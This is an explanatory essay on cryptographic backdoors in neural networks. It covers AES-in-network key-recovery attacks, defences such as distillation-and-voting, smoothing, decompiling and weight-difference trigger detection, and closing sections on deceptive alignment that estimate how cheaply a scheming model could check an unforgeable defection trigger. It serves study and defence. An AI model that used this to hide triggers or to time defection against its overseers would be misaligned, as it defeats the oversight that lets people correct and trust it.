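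These theorems also don't give the number of gates needed for a hidden trigger. In them, n is the length of the input, not the key, and Fan and colleagues count gates after fixing the key, whereas a secret trigger has to arrive with the input.

Two-input gates are also a poor model of neurons, which can add up thousands of inputs. *Threshold circuits* are a closer model. Each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some value, and the number of wires corresponds to the number of non-zero weights. The type of gate matters when depth is limited. Researchers have known since 1989 that a constant-depth circuit of reasonable size cannot be pseudorandom if it uses only AND, OR and NOT gates. Flipping one random input bit seldom changes such a circuit's output, but it changes a random function's output half the time, so a tester needs only two queries to tell them apart with a clear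 advantage.

Constant depth seems to be enough for pseudorandom functions built with threshold gates. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017) cites candidates by Naor and Reingold, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring and related problems. These circuits grow polynomially in size with input length but keep a fixed depth, much as the lattice signature check gets wider but not deeper. Pseudorandomness therefore does not require the ten or more rounds in the design of AES.

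Fan and colleagues show that if constant-depth threshold circuits can compute pseudorandom functions at all, then circuits of depth d can do so on an n-bit input with about n^(1 + c/φᵈ) wires, once d is large enough. Here φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio and c is a constant. Each extra layer divides the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 by about 1.6, so five extra layers divide it by about 11. They also prove an unconditional lower bound of the same form, with a somewhat larger number in place of φ. They don't give c, so the formula can't be used to calculate the number of wires for a 128-bit input.

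Security proofs that need no unproven assumptions exist only for weak opponents. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) describes small-depth circuits whose outputs provably look random to any tester that is a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The proof does not cover a searcher with an ordinary computer, who is not limited to such circuits.

A published AES-128 circuit with precomputed round keys has about 25,800 two-input gates, not counting inverters, while 2n is 256 for a 128-bit block. The comparison is rough because AES produces 128 output bits and the theorem concerns functions with one. By this comparison, a function around a hundred times smaller than AES could exist, but nobody has shown that one with 128-bit security does.

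## Whether the cipher stays secure when inputs are not bits

Cryptographers trust AES because decades of attempts to work out its key from its outputs have failed. Those attempts used blocks of bits, the only inputs AES accepts. A neural network that computes AES also processes other inputs, because its neurons multiply and add whatever numbers they receive. In an example from Shamir, such a network receives a block whose first "bits" are 0.3, −7 and π, and returns a list that begins with −2.7 and √2. AES doesn't define an output for that block, so the evidence that AES is secure doesn't cover what the network's output might reveal about the key.

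Hardware has a similar problem. An AES chip's power draw varies slightly with the data it handles, and attackers have recovered keys from power measurements without finding any flaw in AES itself. Shamir treats a neural network as another analogue system that carries out a digital computation.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their signature theorem for inputs of 0 and 1, and remark that it extends easily to real-valued inputs, for example by letting the sign of each number stand for a bit. That works for the hard-threshold units in their illustration, but a ReLU network's output cannot jump from 0 to 1, so the network must turn some inputs into values between the two. Shamir therefore considers it unreasonable to assume that an attacker will send such a network only zeros and ones.

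### Searching for one corner

Shamir's alternative is the *real-valued query model*, in which the attacker cannot see the weights but can send the network any real numbers and read the real numbers it returns. He illustrates the difference with a search puzzle. A closed box contains one corner function, a single neuron that responds to exactly one pattern of n bits, and the player has to find the pattern. If the player can send only bits, nearly every guess returns 0 and rules out one pattern, so the search takes about 2ⁿ queries, whereas n queries are enough if the player can send real numbers.

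The player starts at the centre of the cube, where every coordinate is 0.5, and in each query raises one coordinate by n. For the pattern 101, the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), and the three queries give:

| Query | Sum inside the ReLU | Output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | The first bit is 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) | −3.5 | 0 | The second bit is 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | The third bit is 1 |

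The sum at the centre is 1 − n/2 for every pattern, so the same method works for all of them. Raising one coordinate by n makes the sum clearly positive if the pattern has a 1 in that place and clearly negative if it has a 0, which reveals that bit. Recovering a 128-bit pattern therefore takes 128 queries instead of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ needed to try every possible pattern.

The trick requires inputs outside the cube. If the box first forced every number into the range from 0 to 1, the neuron would output one minus the total distance between the input and the pattern, summed over all coordinates, or zero if that distance is more than one. No input is at a distance of less than one from more than two patterns, so each query would rule out at most two, and the search would again take about 2ⁿ⁻¹ queries. The same restriction does not protect AES.

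### Recovering an AES key

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial* (2025) compares block ciphers with ReLU networks. Both alternate linear layers with a simple non-linear step, and both contain secrets: round keys in a cipher and weights in a network. The smallest possible change to a cipher's input is one bit, which drastically alters what happens in its S-boxes. But a network's input can change by a hundredth of that, which usually leaves each neuron on the same side of zero, so the output shifts smoothly and the scrambling that protects the key doesn't happen.

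Shamir and his co-authors based an attack on this difference. AES begins by XORing each input bit x with a key bit k, and the simplest network version of XOR computes |x − k|. The attacker sends the same block twice, with x slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and compares the outputs. If k and x are both 1, the inputs 1.01 and 0.99 both give 0.01, so the rest of the network receives identical numbers and the outputs agree. If k is 1 and x is 0, the inputs 0.01 and −0.01 give 0.99 and 1.01, and the outputs will almost always differ. The attacker can therefore learn the 128 key bits one at a time.

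Forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1 prevents this comparison, because the attacker can then nudge a bit in only one direction. The attack on this version uses the S-boxes instead. The S-box turns only the byte 01010010 into eight zeros, so no corner neuron responds to that byte. If the builder has made the corner neurons slightly narrower than the one in the puzzle, a small nudge around that byte has no effect, but a nudge around any other byte changes the S-box's output and usually the final result. The attacker tries different values for one input byte until nudging it no longer changes the output. If that happens at 11110000, the key byte must be 10100010, which turns 11110000 into 01010010. The attacker can find the 16 key bytes one at a time, trying at most 256 values for each.

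Shamir and his co-authors tested the attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 and report a 100 per cent success rate. In sample runs of their released code, the attack found all 128 key bits with 512 pairs of queries in the simple network and 4,096 pairs in the one with restricted inputs. The code can encrypt nearly three million blocks a second, so even the larger attack needs only a few milliseconds of computation.

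Shamir argued in an earlier version of the talk that the attack would still work with the smooth curves that most language models use instead of the ReLU. He builds XOR from two S-shaped curves (sigmoids) and shows that a nudge still has a symmetrical effect for one value of the key bit and an asymmetrical effect for the other. He doesn't report an experiment with sigmoids.

### What the protected version guarantees

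Shamir and his co-authors also found a way to protect any network of this kind. They proved that an attacker could work out a protected cipher's answer to any real-valued query from its answer to a binary one, without knowing the key. Real-valued queries therefore reveal nothing about the key that binary queries would not, and the attacker would have to break AES itself.

A signature check needs a different guarantee because it has no secret key to leak. Instead, the network might accept a list of fractions that is not a signature. A protected check guarantees that anyone who finds a real-valued signature the network accepts can also find a binary one that the original scheme accepts, which would mean breaking the scheme.

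The lattice check that Goldwasser and colleagues describe illustrates the danger. For a fixed message, its equations are linear in the signature. With two signature bits, one of them might be

6σ₁ + 10σ₂ = 5 (mod 16).

No choice of bits satisfies this, since the left-hand side can only be 0, 6, 10 or 16, and 16 counts as 0. But σ₁ = 5/6 and σ₂ = 0 satisfy it. With many equations and more signature bits than equations, linear algebra would generally find suitable fractions quickly. The scheme is hard to forge only because the signature must consist of bits, or at least small whole numbers. If a ReLU version let fractions reach the equations, its signatures would be easy to forge even though the scheme itself is secure.

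The protection adds a constant number of layers and a small number of neurons. In the released benchmarks, it increases running time by 2.8 per cent for a single block and 0.3 per cent for a batch of 10,000. Both increases are about a hundredth of a millisecond, so most of the extra time doesn't seem to depend on the number of blocks.

The proof holds only if the attacker cannot see the weights and the network calculates with exact real numbers, and both conditions matter in practice.

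### The replies of 2026

Computers don't calculate with exact real numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1. Rounding errors like this can invalidate a proof that treats the arithmetic as exact.

In September 2026, Kim and Lee recovered the first round key from the protected version of AES-128 with 128 chosen queries, using an input value that the protection fails to round to a bit. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, which range from 16 to 64 bits, so more precise arithmetic doesn't solve the problem. They also propose a further safeguard that blocks their attack without changing the cipher or weakening the original proof. It is still an open question whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision.

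Before the first round, AES combines the block with a 128-bit round key. In AES-128, this round key is the entire secret key, so recovering it breaks the cipher completely. In AES-256, it is only half of the secret key, and guessing the other half would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. In AES-192, 64 bits remain, and trying every possible value would take 213 days at a trillion guesses a second.

Two preprints disagree about how much of the secret key attacks on unprotected networks can recover. In April 2026, Kwangjo Kim reported recovering the full key for all three AES key lengths, succeeding on all 1,000 random keys he tried for each length. By his formula, AES-256 takes on the order of 1,800 queries. Five months later, Kim and Lee (a different Kim) wrote that the known attacks on the unprotected version recover only the first round key. Their own attack recovers the second round key of AES-256,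 and with it the other half of the secret key, in about 2³⁹ (550 billion) queries.

The two results may differ because they assume attackers with different access. Kwangjo Kim's count grows with the number of rounds, which would make sense if the attacker could query the key layer of each round directly. He also lists "Synthetic Oracle Model" among his keywords. An outsider who can query only the complete cipher couldn't do this. If this reading is right, the two results are compatible, and Kim and Lee's better describes what an outsider can do. At the speed of the released code, 2³⁹ queries would take a little over two days. Passing the same amount of text through GPT-2 Large at its benchmark speed would take about a year.

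Kim (2026), in *Neural Leakage–based Cryptanalysis of LowMC with Linear Complexity*, extends the idea to LowMC, the cipher used in the Picnic signature scheme. LowMC derives its round keys from the secret key by linear operations, so an attacker who has the first round key can efficiently reconstruct the secret key. Kim reports recovering keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, but in a leakage model he proposes himself. The result has little bearing on ordinary Picnic software, which computes with bits, so an attacker cannot send it fractions.

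### Typed messages and internal activations

The real-valued query model mostly doesn't apply to someone who uses a language model through a chat window. The user sends text, which a program splits into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the user can't submit an input that falls between two tokens. Shamir finds this restriction unreasonable for neural networks in general, but chat products do impose it.

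The attacks also rely on comparing the cipher's output before and after a nudge, but a user cannot see that output. The trigger check only passes or fails, and it fails on almost every input. A nudge that changed the cipher's output would still leave the check failing and the model's reply unchanged.

Users may still be able to get some fractions into a circuit. Attention layers compute averages, so unusual text might deliver a value such as 1/3 to a circuit whose builder expected a bit. Models that accept images give users finer control, because each pixel's brightness typically has 256 levels. It is unclear how much of that control would reach a circuit deep inside a model, and it would depend on how carefully the builder had converted the input into bits.

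An auditor who has the weights can copy the circuit out of the model, feed any numbers into any of its layers and read every intermediate value. The auditor can also bypass the protection, because it surrounds the cipher without changing the calculation inside. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot see the weights, so it doesn't apply to a model whose weights are published.

But an auditor seldom needs these attacks to find a stored key, because someone who understands the circuit can read the key from the weights. Cryptographers have tried to write AES programs that hide the key even from people who have the program, and others have repeatedly broken the published attempts. The real-valued attacks matter more when the network's owner keeps the weights private. Shamir suggests, for example, that a network could check whether a prompt comes from an authorised user, or add a cryptographic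 watermark to its output.

### Which secrets the attacks recover

The attacks on AES recover a key that the network already contains. Suppose a builder stores an AES key in the weights and makes the check pass when the encrypted input equals a fixed target. An auditor who recovers the key can decrypt the target to get the trigger. Such a backdoor is not unelicitable, however long the key is and whether or not the builder protects the circuit.

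A check that hashes its input, or uses its input as the key to encrypt a public block, contains no secret key to recover. The trigger is supplied as input, and the attacker already knows whatever they send. An auditor needs an input that produces the required result, and the key-recovery attacks don't provide one.

Real-valued queries cannot make it easier to find a trigger made of bits unless the hash function itself is weak. Anyone with the weights can see the algorithm and the target digest, so a searcher could build the same network from scratch and feed it as many fractional inputs as they liked. If this led to a string with the target digest, the searcher would have inverted the hash function using only public information. The same reasoning applies to signature checks. It does not apply to a cipher network with a hidden key, because outsiders cannot build a copy, so its outputs can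 reveal information they couldn't have calculated themselves.

| Check | Secret stored in the weights | What an auditor can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase in one corner neuron | The phrase | The phrase |
| Cipher with a stored key | The key | The key, and from it a trigger |
| Secret hashed, or used as an AES key | None | Possibly a fractional input that passes |
| Digital signature | None | Possibly a fractional signature that passes |

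The argument about public information doesn't rule out the fractional inputs in the last two rows. The lattice equation with the solution 5/6 shows that such inputs can be easy to find in some circuits. The AES attacks don't show how hard they are to find in a network that computes SHA-256, because those attacks recover keys and don't invert anything. An auditor who found one could use it to observe the model's hidden behaviour, but overwriting the result of the check would be simpler. The fractions would not reveal the password, since no text corresponds to them.

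If a language model accepts only text, fractional inputs that fool the circuit don't contradict the claim that a hashed or signed trigger is unelicitable, because that claim concerns inputs someone could actually send. The trigger is less secure in models that take numbers directly. The loan model in Goldwasser and colleagues' example reads amounts and other figures from an application. If its signature check were made of unprotected ReLU neurons, an applicant who had the weights might find figures that pass the check without buying a signature from the firm that planted the backdoor.

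## What defenders can do when search fails

A bank that bought a tampered loan model does not have to know which applications set off the backdoor, as long as it can stop them from working. It also has an advantage over anyone searching the weights for a trigger, because a dishonest applicant who uses a trigger submits it as an ordinary input. The bank can examine that one application instead of every possible one.

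### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues model this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. The clean and backdoored versions of the model must both come from a fixed class F of such functions. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f.
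2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who has now seen x*, chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender, who has the function's full description and can run it on random inputs from D, accepts the input or rejects it as a trigger.

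The defender never sees both f and f*, and guessing wins half the time. The class F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Defence would generally be impossible without the random draw in the second step. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was the original.

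The attacker must also commit to f before seeing x*. Suppose F contains only corner functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single input, and D is uniform. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could pick an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. The defender would then receive a random corner function and an unrelated input in both cases, and could only guess. Because the attacker has to commit first, f already outputs 1 on some other input, so f* must output 1 on x*. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1, because f almost never outputs 1 on a random input.

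How well a defender can do depends on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of F, which measures how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with zeros and ones, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Corner functions have VC dimension 1, because a single input can get either label but no corner function outputs 1 on two inputs.

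For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore nearly certain to succeed if the disagreement rate ε is small compared with 1/VC(F). ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, which is 774 million for GPT-2 Large. A trigger that contains a random 128-bit string would make the two models disagree on about one input in 3 × 10³⁸. The rarity that defeats a searcher thus puts the trigger far inside the range where this kind of defence is possible.

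### Learning a fresh copy and taking a vote

The method behind the theorem, which ARC calls "distillation plus ensembling", works without searching for the trigger. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, trains a new function from scratch on the outputs, and evaluates the new function on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this several times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority output differs from the suspect function's output on that input, the defender rejects the input.

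Copies learned from random samples of a clean function mostly agree with it. Random samples from a backdoored function f* rarely include an input where it differs from the clean function f, so the copies learn f and give f's answer on the trigger. This step also relies on the trigger being random, because a learner's accuracy is only an average over inputs drawn from D.

Too few samples make a copy inaccurate, and too many make it likely that at least one is an input on which the functions disagree. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) samples for each copy, where ε is the disagreement rate, so that on average at most a fifth of the copies learn from such an input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a disagreement rate of one in a million, each copy learns from about 200,000 samples. With enough votes, the defender then loses at most about 1.5 per cent of games.

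Another method in the paper draws a random function from the neighbourhood of the suspect function and compares their answers. The neighbourhood has to be small enough that its members behave like the original, and large enough that the neighbourhoods of f and f* are nearly the same. This method works almost as well as voting.

For language models, both methods are closer to proofs of possibility than practical tools. The learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, and even an approximate version would require training several models. The copies would also word their replies differently from the original, so disagreement would be harder to interpret than with answers of 0 or 1. The theorem also doesn't cover a password that the builder made up rather than drew from ordinary text. Still, there would be no reason for a copy trained on ordinary conversations to contain a check that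 never passed during its training. ARC is less optimistic about hidden behaviour that arises in normal training, because a copy might acquire it in the same way.

### Defenders with limited time

Christiano and colleagues also study defenders limited to polynomial time. If some efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the voting method becomes efficient too. Defence can also be easier than learning. In one of their examples, the attacker starts with a collection of random functions, which no one can learn efficiently, and can override a function's answer on one chosen input. Each function's description lists that input openly, so the defender only has to compare it with the input received.

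An auditor who has found a hash check in a model's weights can copy it out and run it on every incoming message, even without knowing the password. A message that passes is a trigger, and the defender can block it before the model replies. Running the hash in ordinary software takes far less computation than generating one reply with a language model. The first blocked message would also reveal the password. If the model checks a signature instead, the blocked message would reveal only one signed message, but the copied verifier would still catch later ones.

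This defence requires the defender to have found and understood the check. The main negative result, proved by Christiano and colleagues, concerns functions that nobody can read. If F contains all circuits of polynomial size, a polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. They assume that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. The latter is a way of rewriting circuits so that if two circuits behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.

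In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker replaces the key with a restricted one that works on every input except the trigger, inserts the opposite answer for the trigger, and obfuscates the result. To anyone with only the restricted key, the correct answer on the trigger looks like a random bit, so the wrong answer looks equally plausible. A defender with the original key could easily tell which is correct.

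The theorem describes the hardest functions in a very large class, so it doesn't show that a defender would miss a plain hash check inside an otherwise ordinary language model. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length.

### Detection from the path through a decision tree

For decision trees, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When D is uniform and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender only needs to count how many bits the tree checks and reject the input if there are too many.

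Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after j questions in the clean tree and k questions in the backdoored one. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. If they disagree on a fraction ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, then j + k is at least 60, and one of the two paths has at least 30 questions. In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going that deep. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, where the defender can see it.

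Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses how a function computes its answer. Such a defence might work against a compiled hash check, because the check's final comparison succeeds only on the trigger. A monitor could record which neurons activate on ordinary text and flag any message that activates a neuron that never activated on that text. Large models may have many neurons that rarely activate, so false alarms could be a problem.

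A circuit can hide a trigger even if no rare events occur inside it. Thomas Read found a formula whose output differs from a simple formula's on only one input, although every gate in it receives each possible combination of input values at least an eighth of the time. Monitoring individual gates would reveal nothing unusual. An equivalent formula does contain a part that is almost never 1, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that defenders might rewrite formulas before inspecting them.

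### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to make triggers ineffective without identifying them. In their 2022 paper on planting backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. For a model h with outputs between −1 and 1, let h̃(x) be the average of h(x + t), where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. For any two inputs x and y,

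|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − y‖.

The inequality holds for any model, even one built maliciously. With σ = 40, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 changes the smoothed answer by less than 0.1. For a trigger that moves it by 40, the bound is about 3.8, which is useless because two answers can't differ by more than 2.

More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. If the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are uniform over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of input coordinates. The defender can measure the lost accuracy by testing the smoothed model on inputs with known answers. Estimating the average also takes many runs, and by a standard bound about 1,060 are enough to come within 0.1 of it with 99 per cent confidence.

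The method assumes that triggers are small changes to the input, and that the defender knows roughly how small. This is plausible for a loan application with altered last digits, but not for a long secret string in a prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues note that similar theorems hold for strings of bits, with random flips as the noise and the number of differing bits as the distance. But a twenty-character password takes up 160 bits, and noise on a larger scale than that would make a short message unreadable.

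A hashed password might fail under much weaker noise, because the check rejects it if a single character is wrong. If each character had a one-in-ten chance of changing, a twenty-character password would survive only 12 per cent of the time. The theorem does not guarantee that noise this weak would work, and the noise would garble every honest message. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that a builder can make their signature construction tolerate some noise.

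A more basic problem is that the similar answers smoothing gives to nearby inputs may all be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) describes an attacker who corrupts the model's answers on every input near a chosen one. This barely affects the model's overall accuracy, but averaging over the neighbourhood returns the attacker's answer.

Defenders can instead query the model on inputs that are individually random but together determine the answer. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 and someone has tampered with its answer to 47 + 38. The user picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 47 + 71 and 38 − 71. The program returns 18 and 67, which add to 85, the correct answer, although it never received the original question. If the program is wrong on 15 per cent of questions, a calculation like this goes wrong at most about 39 per cent of the time, so a majority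 vote over many of them is reliable.

The 2024 paper extends this idea to learned models whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a Boolean function dominated by a few simple patterns. The defender gets a complete clean model for the Boolean functions, and a cleaned answer to one input at a time for the linear functions and polynomials. The attacker may choose that input, so this setting is closer to the password case than to the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the trigger is random. But the guarantee depends on the mathematical structure of the correct answers. The method does not currently apply to chatbots because nobody knows how to split a prompt into random prompts whose replies combine into the right reply.

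### Decompiling a compiled model

A defender who has the weights can also try to translate them back into a program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled each one with Tracr, and trained a second transformer to recover the program from the weights. The decompiler treats each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece.

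On 1,000 new programs, 26 per cent of the decompiler's outputs matched the original exactly and 73 per cent computed the same function. These results are encouraging for weights derived from a written algorithm, but the programs had only 5 to 12 lines, and the decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiled. Thurnherr and Riesen list the dense, unstructured weights of trained models as an obstacle, and such weights would surround a cipher inside a language model.

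Testing a decompiled program would also be harder if it contained a cryptographic check. When Thurnherr and Riesen looked for duplicates in their dataset, they counted two programs as the same function if both gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs. A program that outputs 1 only for a secret password would match one that always outputs 0.

An auditor who suspects a standard algorithm can look for known digests among the model's internal values, as the student who solved Jane Street's puzzle did, without needing a general decompiler. A large model would have many more values to compare, and the auditor might not know which part of the input the circuit reads.

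### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports recovering part of a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly. When a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first, the backdoored models instead agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

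The auditor needs the original model and about six harmless fine-tuned versions of it. For each weight matrix, they subtract a harmless version's weights from the suspect model's to get a difference matrix ΔW. For each token in the vocabulary, the auditor then calculates the length of ΔW · x, where x is the vector that normally represents that token at that layer. This length is large if the suspect's fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

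These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. The scores from two unrelated harmless models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score is above its average in harmless models, and reports the token with the highest result. For "Quartz ledger:", the method reported "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates.

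The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. When an attacker who knew the method trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, recovery fell to 0 of 2 and the backdoor was not weakened. These results come from a single-author preprint whose main experiments used models with at most about half a billion parameters.

The method seems unable to detect a hashed trigger, because a compiled hash function processes every token by the same rules, whatever the password is. A model that learns to respond to "ledger", by contrast, has to change how its layers treat that token. Khilar says the method succeeded because fine-tuning installed the backdoors, whereas the cryptographic impossibility results concern attackers who construct the weights.

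Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct a check that reached the model only through the labels of its training examples. The defender runs the attacker's own training procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. These must include examples that do and don't set off the backdoor, which might come from deliberate testing or past incidents. The proof does not cover checks written directly into the weights.

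Kaneko argues that a defender should try to recover the check, because an attacker can replace any trigger the defender blocks. If a hash or signature circuit is undisguised, finding it is enough to recover the check.

Comparing a model's weights with those of the original could also help to find the circuit. In Khilar's experiments, harmless fine-tuning changed the affected weights by only about 0.1 per cent of their overall size. An AES check built as described earlier would replace the weights of some 50,000 neurons, so if someone inserted one into a published model, the comparison should show a conspicuous block of changes. The comparison is impossible if the circuit was already there when the developer first released the model.

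### Removing the circuit

An auditor who has found a check can confirm the diagnosis by forcing the check to pass, then disconnect it by setting to zero the weights that carry its result. The trigger then has no effect, even if the auditor doesn't know what it is. If the cipher has its own neurons, as the earlier size estimates assume, this should leave the model's other abilities intact. The model could still contain another trigger circuit.

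Without a known location, removal is much less reliable. Khilar tried several treatments on 17 models with learned backdoors:

| Treatment | Triggered prompts that succeed | Correct answers without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| One more round of fine-tuning on clean data | 99% | 87% |
| Weight edit aimed at the recovered token | 14% | 82% |
| Weight edit aimed at a random token | 65% | 84% |

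Further fine-tuning on clean data, the obvious remedy, had almost no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that retraining can also leave signature-based backdoors intact, so defenders can't rely on it to remove hand-written circuits either.

The edit aimed at the recovered token worked much better, but deleting that token from each prompt worked about as well. In a test on six trigger phrases, deletion reduced the success rate to 5 per cent and the edit to 10 per cent. Both remedies require knowing part of the trigger, which a hashed check doesn't reveal. Restoring all the weights that Khilar's method examines to their original values left the success rate at 97 per cent, so the method finds a trace of the learned backdoor, not its mechanism. In this respect, a hand-written circuit is easier to remove than a learned backdoor once someone has found it.

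A more drastic option is to replace the model with a new one trained from scratch on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. Those prompts never pass the trigger check, so the new model would not see the hidden behavior during training. It would probably lose some of the original's abilities, and training it could be expensive.

### Controlling who can edit the weights

Writing a circuit into a model requires access to its weights, so defenders can prevent the attack by controlling that access, even if they couldn't detect the circuit. A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of a finished model's weight file, and anyone who downloads a copy can compute its hash and compare the two. The customer-service company described earlier could use this to rule out tampering by whoever supplied its copy.

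Comparing a model file's digest with the developer's shows only that the file has not changed since the developer computed theirs. It does not protect against a dishonest developer, or against an employee who inserted a circuit before then. Legitimate changes such as fine-tuning also alter the digest, so an organisation would need to record each version, who produced it and which earlier version it came from.

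Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger safeguard for outsourced training in the 2022 paper. The firm that trains the model would give the customer a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would fail if someone added a circuit by hand afterwards. It would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because some of the paper's backdoors tamper only with these. The customer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

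Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than training. The proof also works only when the customer has specified the training procedure. A bank that hires a firm for its expertise has no procedure of its own to check the firm's work against. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future research.

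## Whether training could produce such a circuit

Version records and proofs of training guard against someone who edits the weights, but not against an agreed training procedure that, run honestly, produces a model with hidden behaviour. Christiano had this second case in mind with RSA-2048. A hand-written circuit is only indirect evidence about this case, because a person chose the secret and wrote the check.

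### Training in the attacker's place

*Deceptive alignment*, which many writers call scheming, is the possibility that an AI system deliberately behaves well in training so that it can act uncooperatively later. ARC treats it as a special kind of backdoor, with training in place of the attacker. The deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored model, and the model its developers hoped for corresponds to the clean one. The clue that training is over, which ARC calls a *defection trigger*, corresponds to the password.

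The analogy is weakest at that last point, because the defences that Christiano and colleagues analysed rely on a random trigger, whereas a deceptively aligned model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. ARC suggests studying other limits on the attacker, such as requiring the original function to come from a dataset or letting the defender see the attacker's computation.

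A developer can record its own training run from start to finish, whereas a bank that hires a dishonest contractor never sees how its model was built. ARC thinks such a record might make detection feasible even when nobody can read the finished network, much as the attacker's secret key would in ARC's impossibility proof.

### The extra reasoning a schemer needs

The analogy doesn't show how likely training is to produce a schemer. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines arguments for and against this outcome. One argument against it is that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip, so if training favours models that make good use of limited computation, it should favour models that don't scheme.

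Carlsmith separates three kinds of extra reasoning. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to check, often and accurately, whether the time to act has come. It may also choose to sabotage its overseers' work in the meantime, which requires it to avoid detection.

He thinks the first is plausibly easy and the second harder, at least for models only somewhat more capable than people, because overseers can stage false opportunities. He compares the model to someone planning a theft in a surveillance state, where the police constantly set traps and control much of what the planner hears. A model that spends too much effort on checking does worse at its task, so training penalises it. If it is too cautious, its overseers have more time to improve their methods.

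Carlsmith's rough estimate starts from a network of 1,000 layers that takes up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. He assumes that deciding to play along takes ten of those steps, and that no useful work happens until the decision is complete. Scheming then uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation. But a schemer can have a simpler goal, since almost any long-term goal would lead it to play along. He estimates that this saves at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001 per cent. The share of computation used is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

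### What a cheap check changes

A cryptographic trigger would remove much of the difficulty in the second kind of reasoning. Overseers can't stage a false opportunity if it requires a signal they can't produce, so the model only has to test what it receives. Benchmarks by Shamir and his co-authors suggest that encrypting one AES block takes around 1 per cent of the time GPT-2 Large needs for 2,048 tokens. The same comparison gives about 0.02 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which is a fifth of Carlsmith's figure for the decision to play along, and the share would be smaller in a larger model.

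The check would also take up little storage. Depending on the layout, the S-boxes of AES-128 have between half a million and 1.6 million non-zero weights, which is close to the million parameters Carlsmith allows for a concept such as honesty. The check would not have to delay the model's other work either. Carlsmith assumes in his estimate that useful work has to wait, but he mentions parallel processing as a reason to doubt this.

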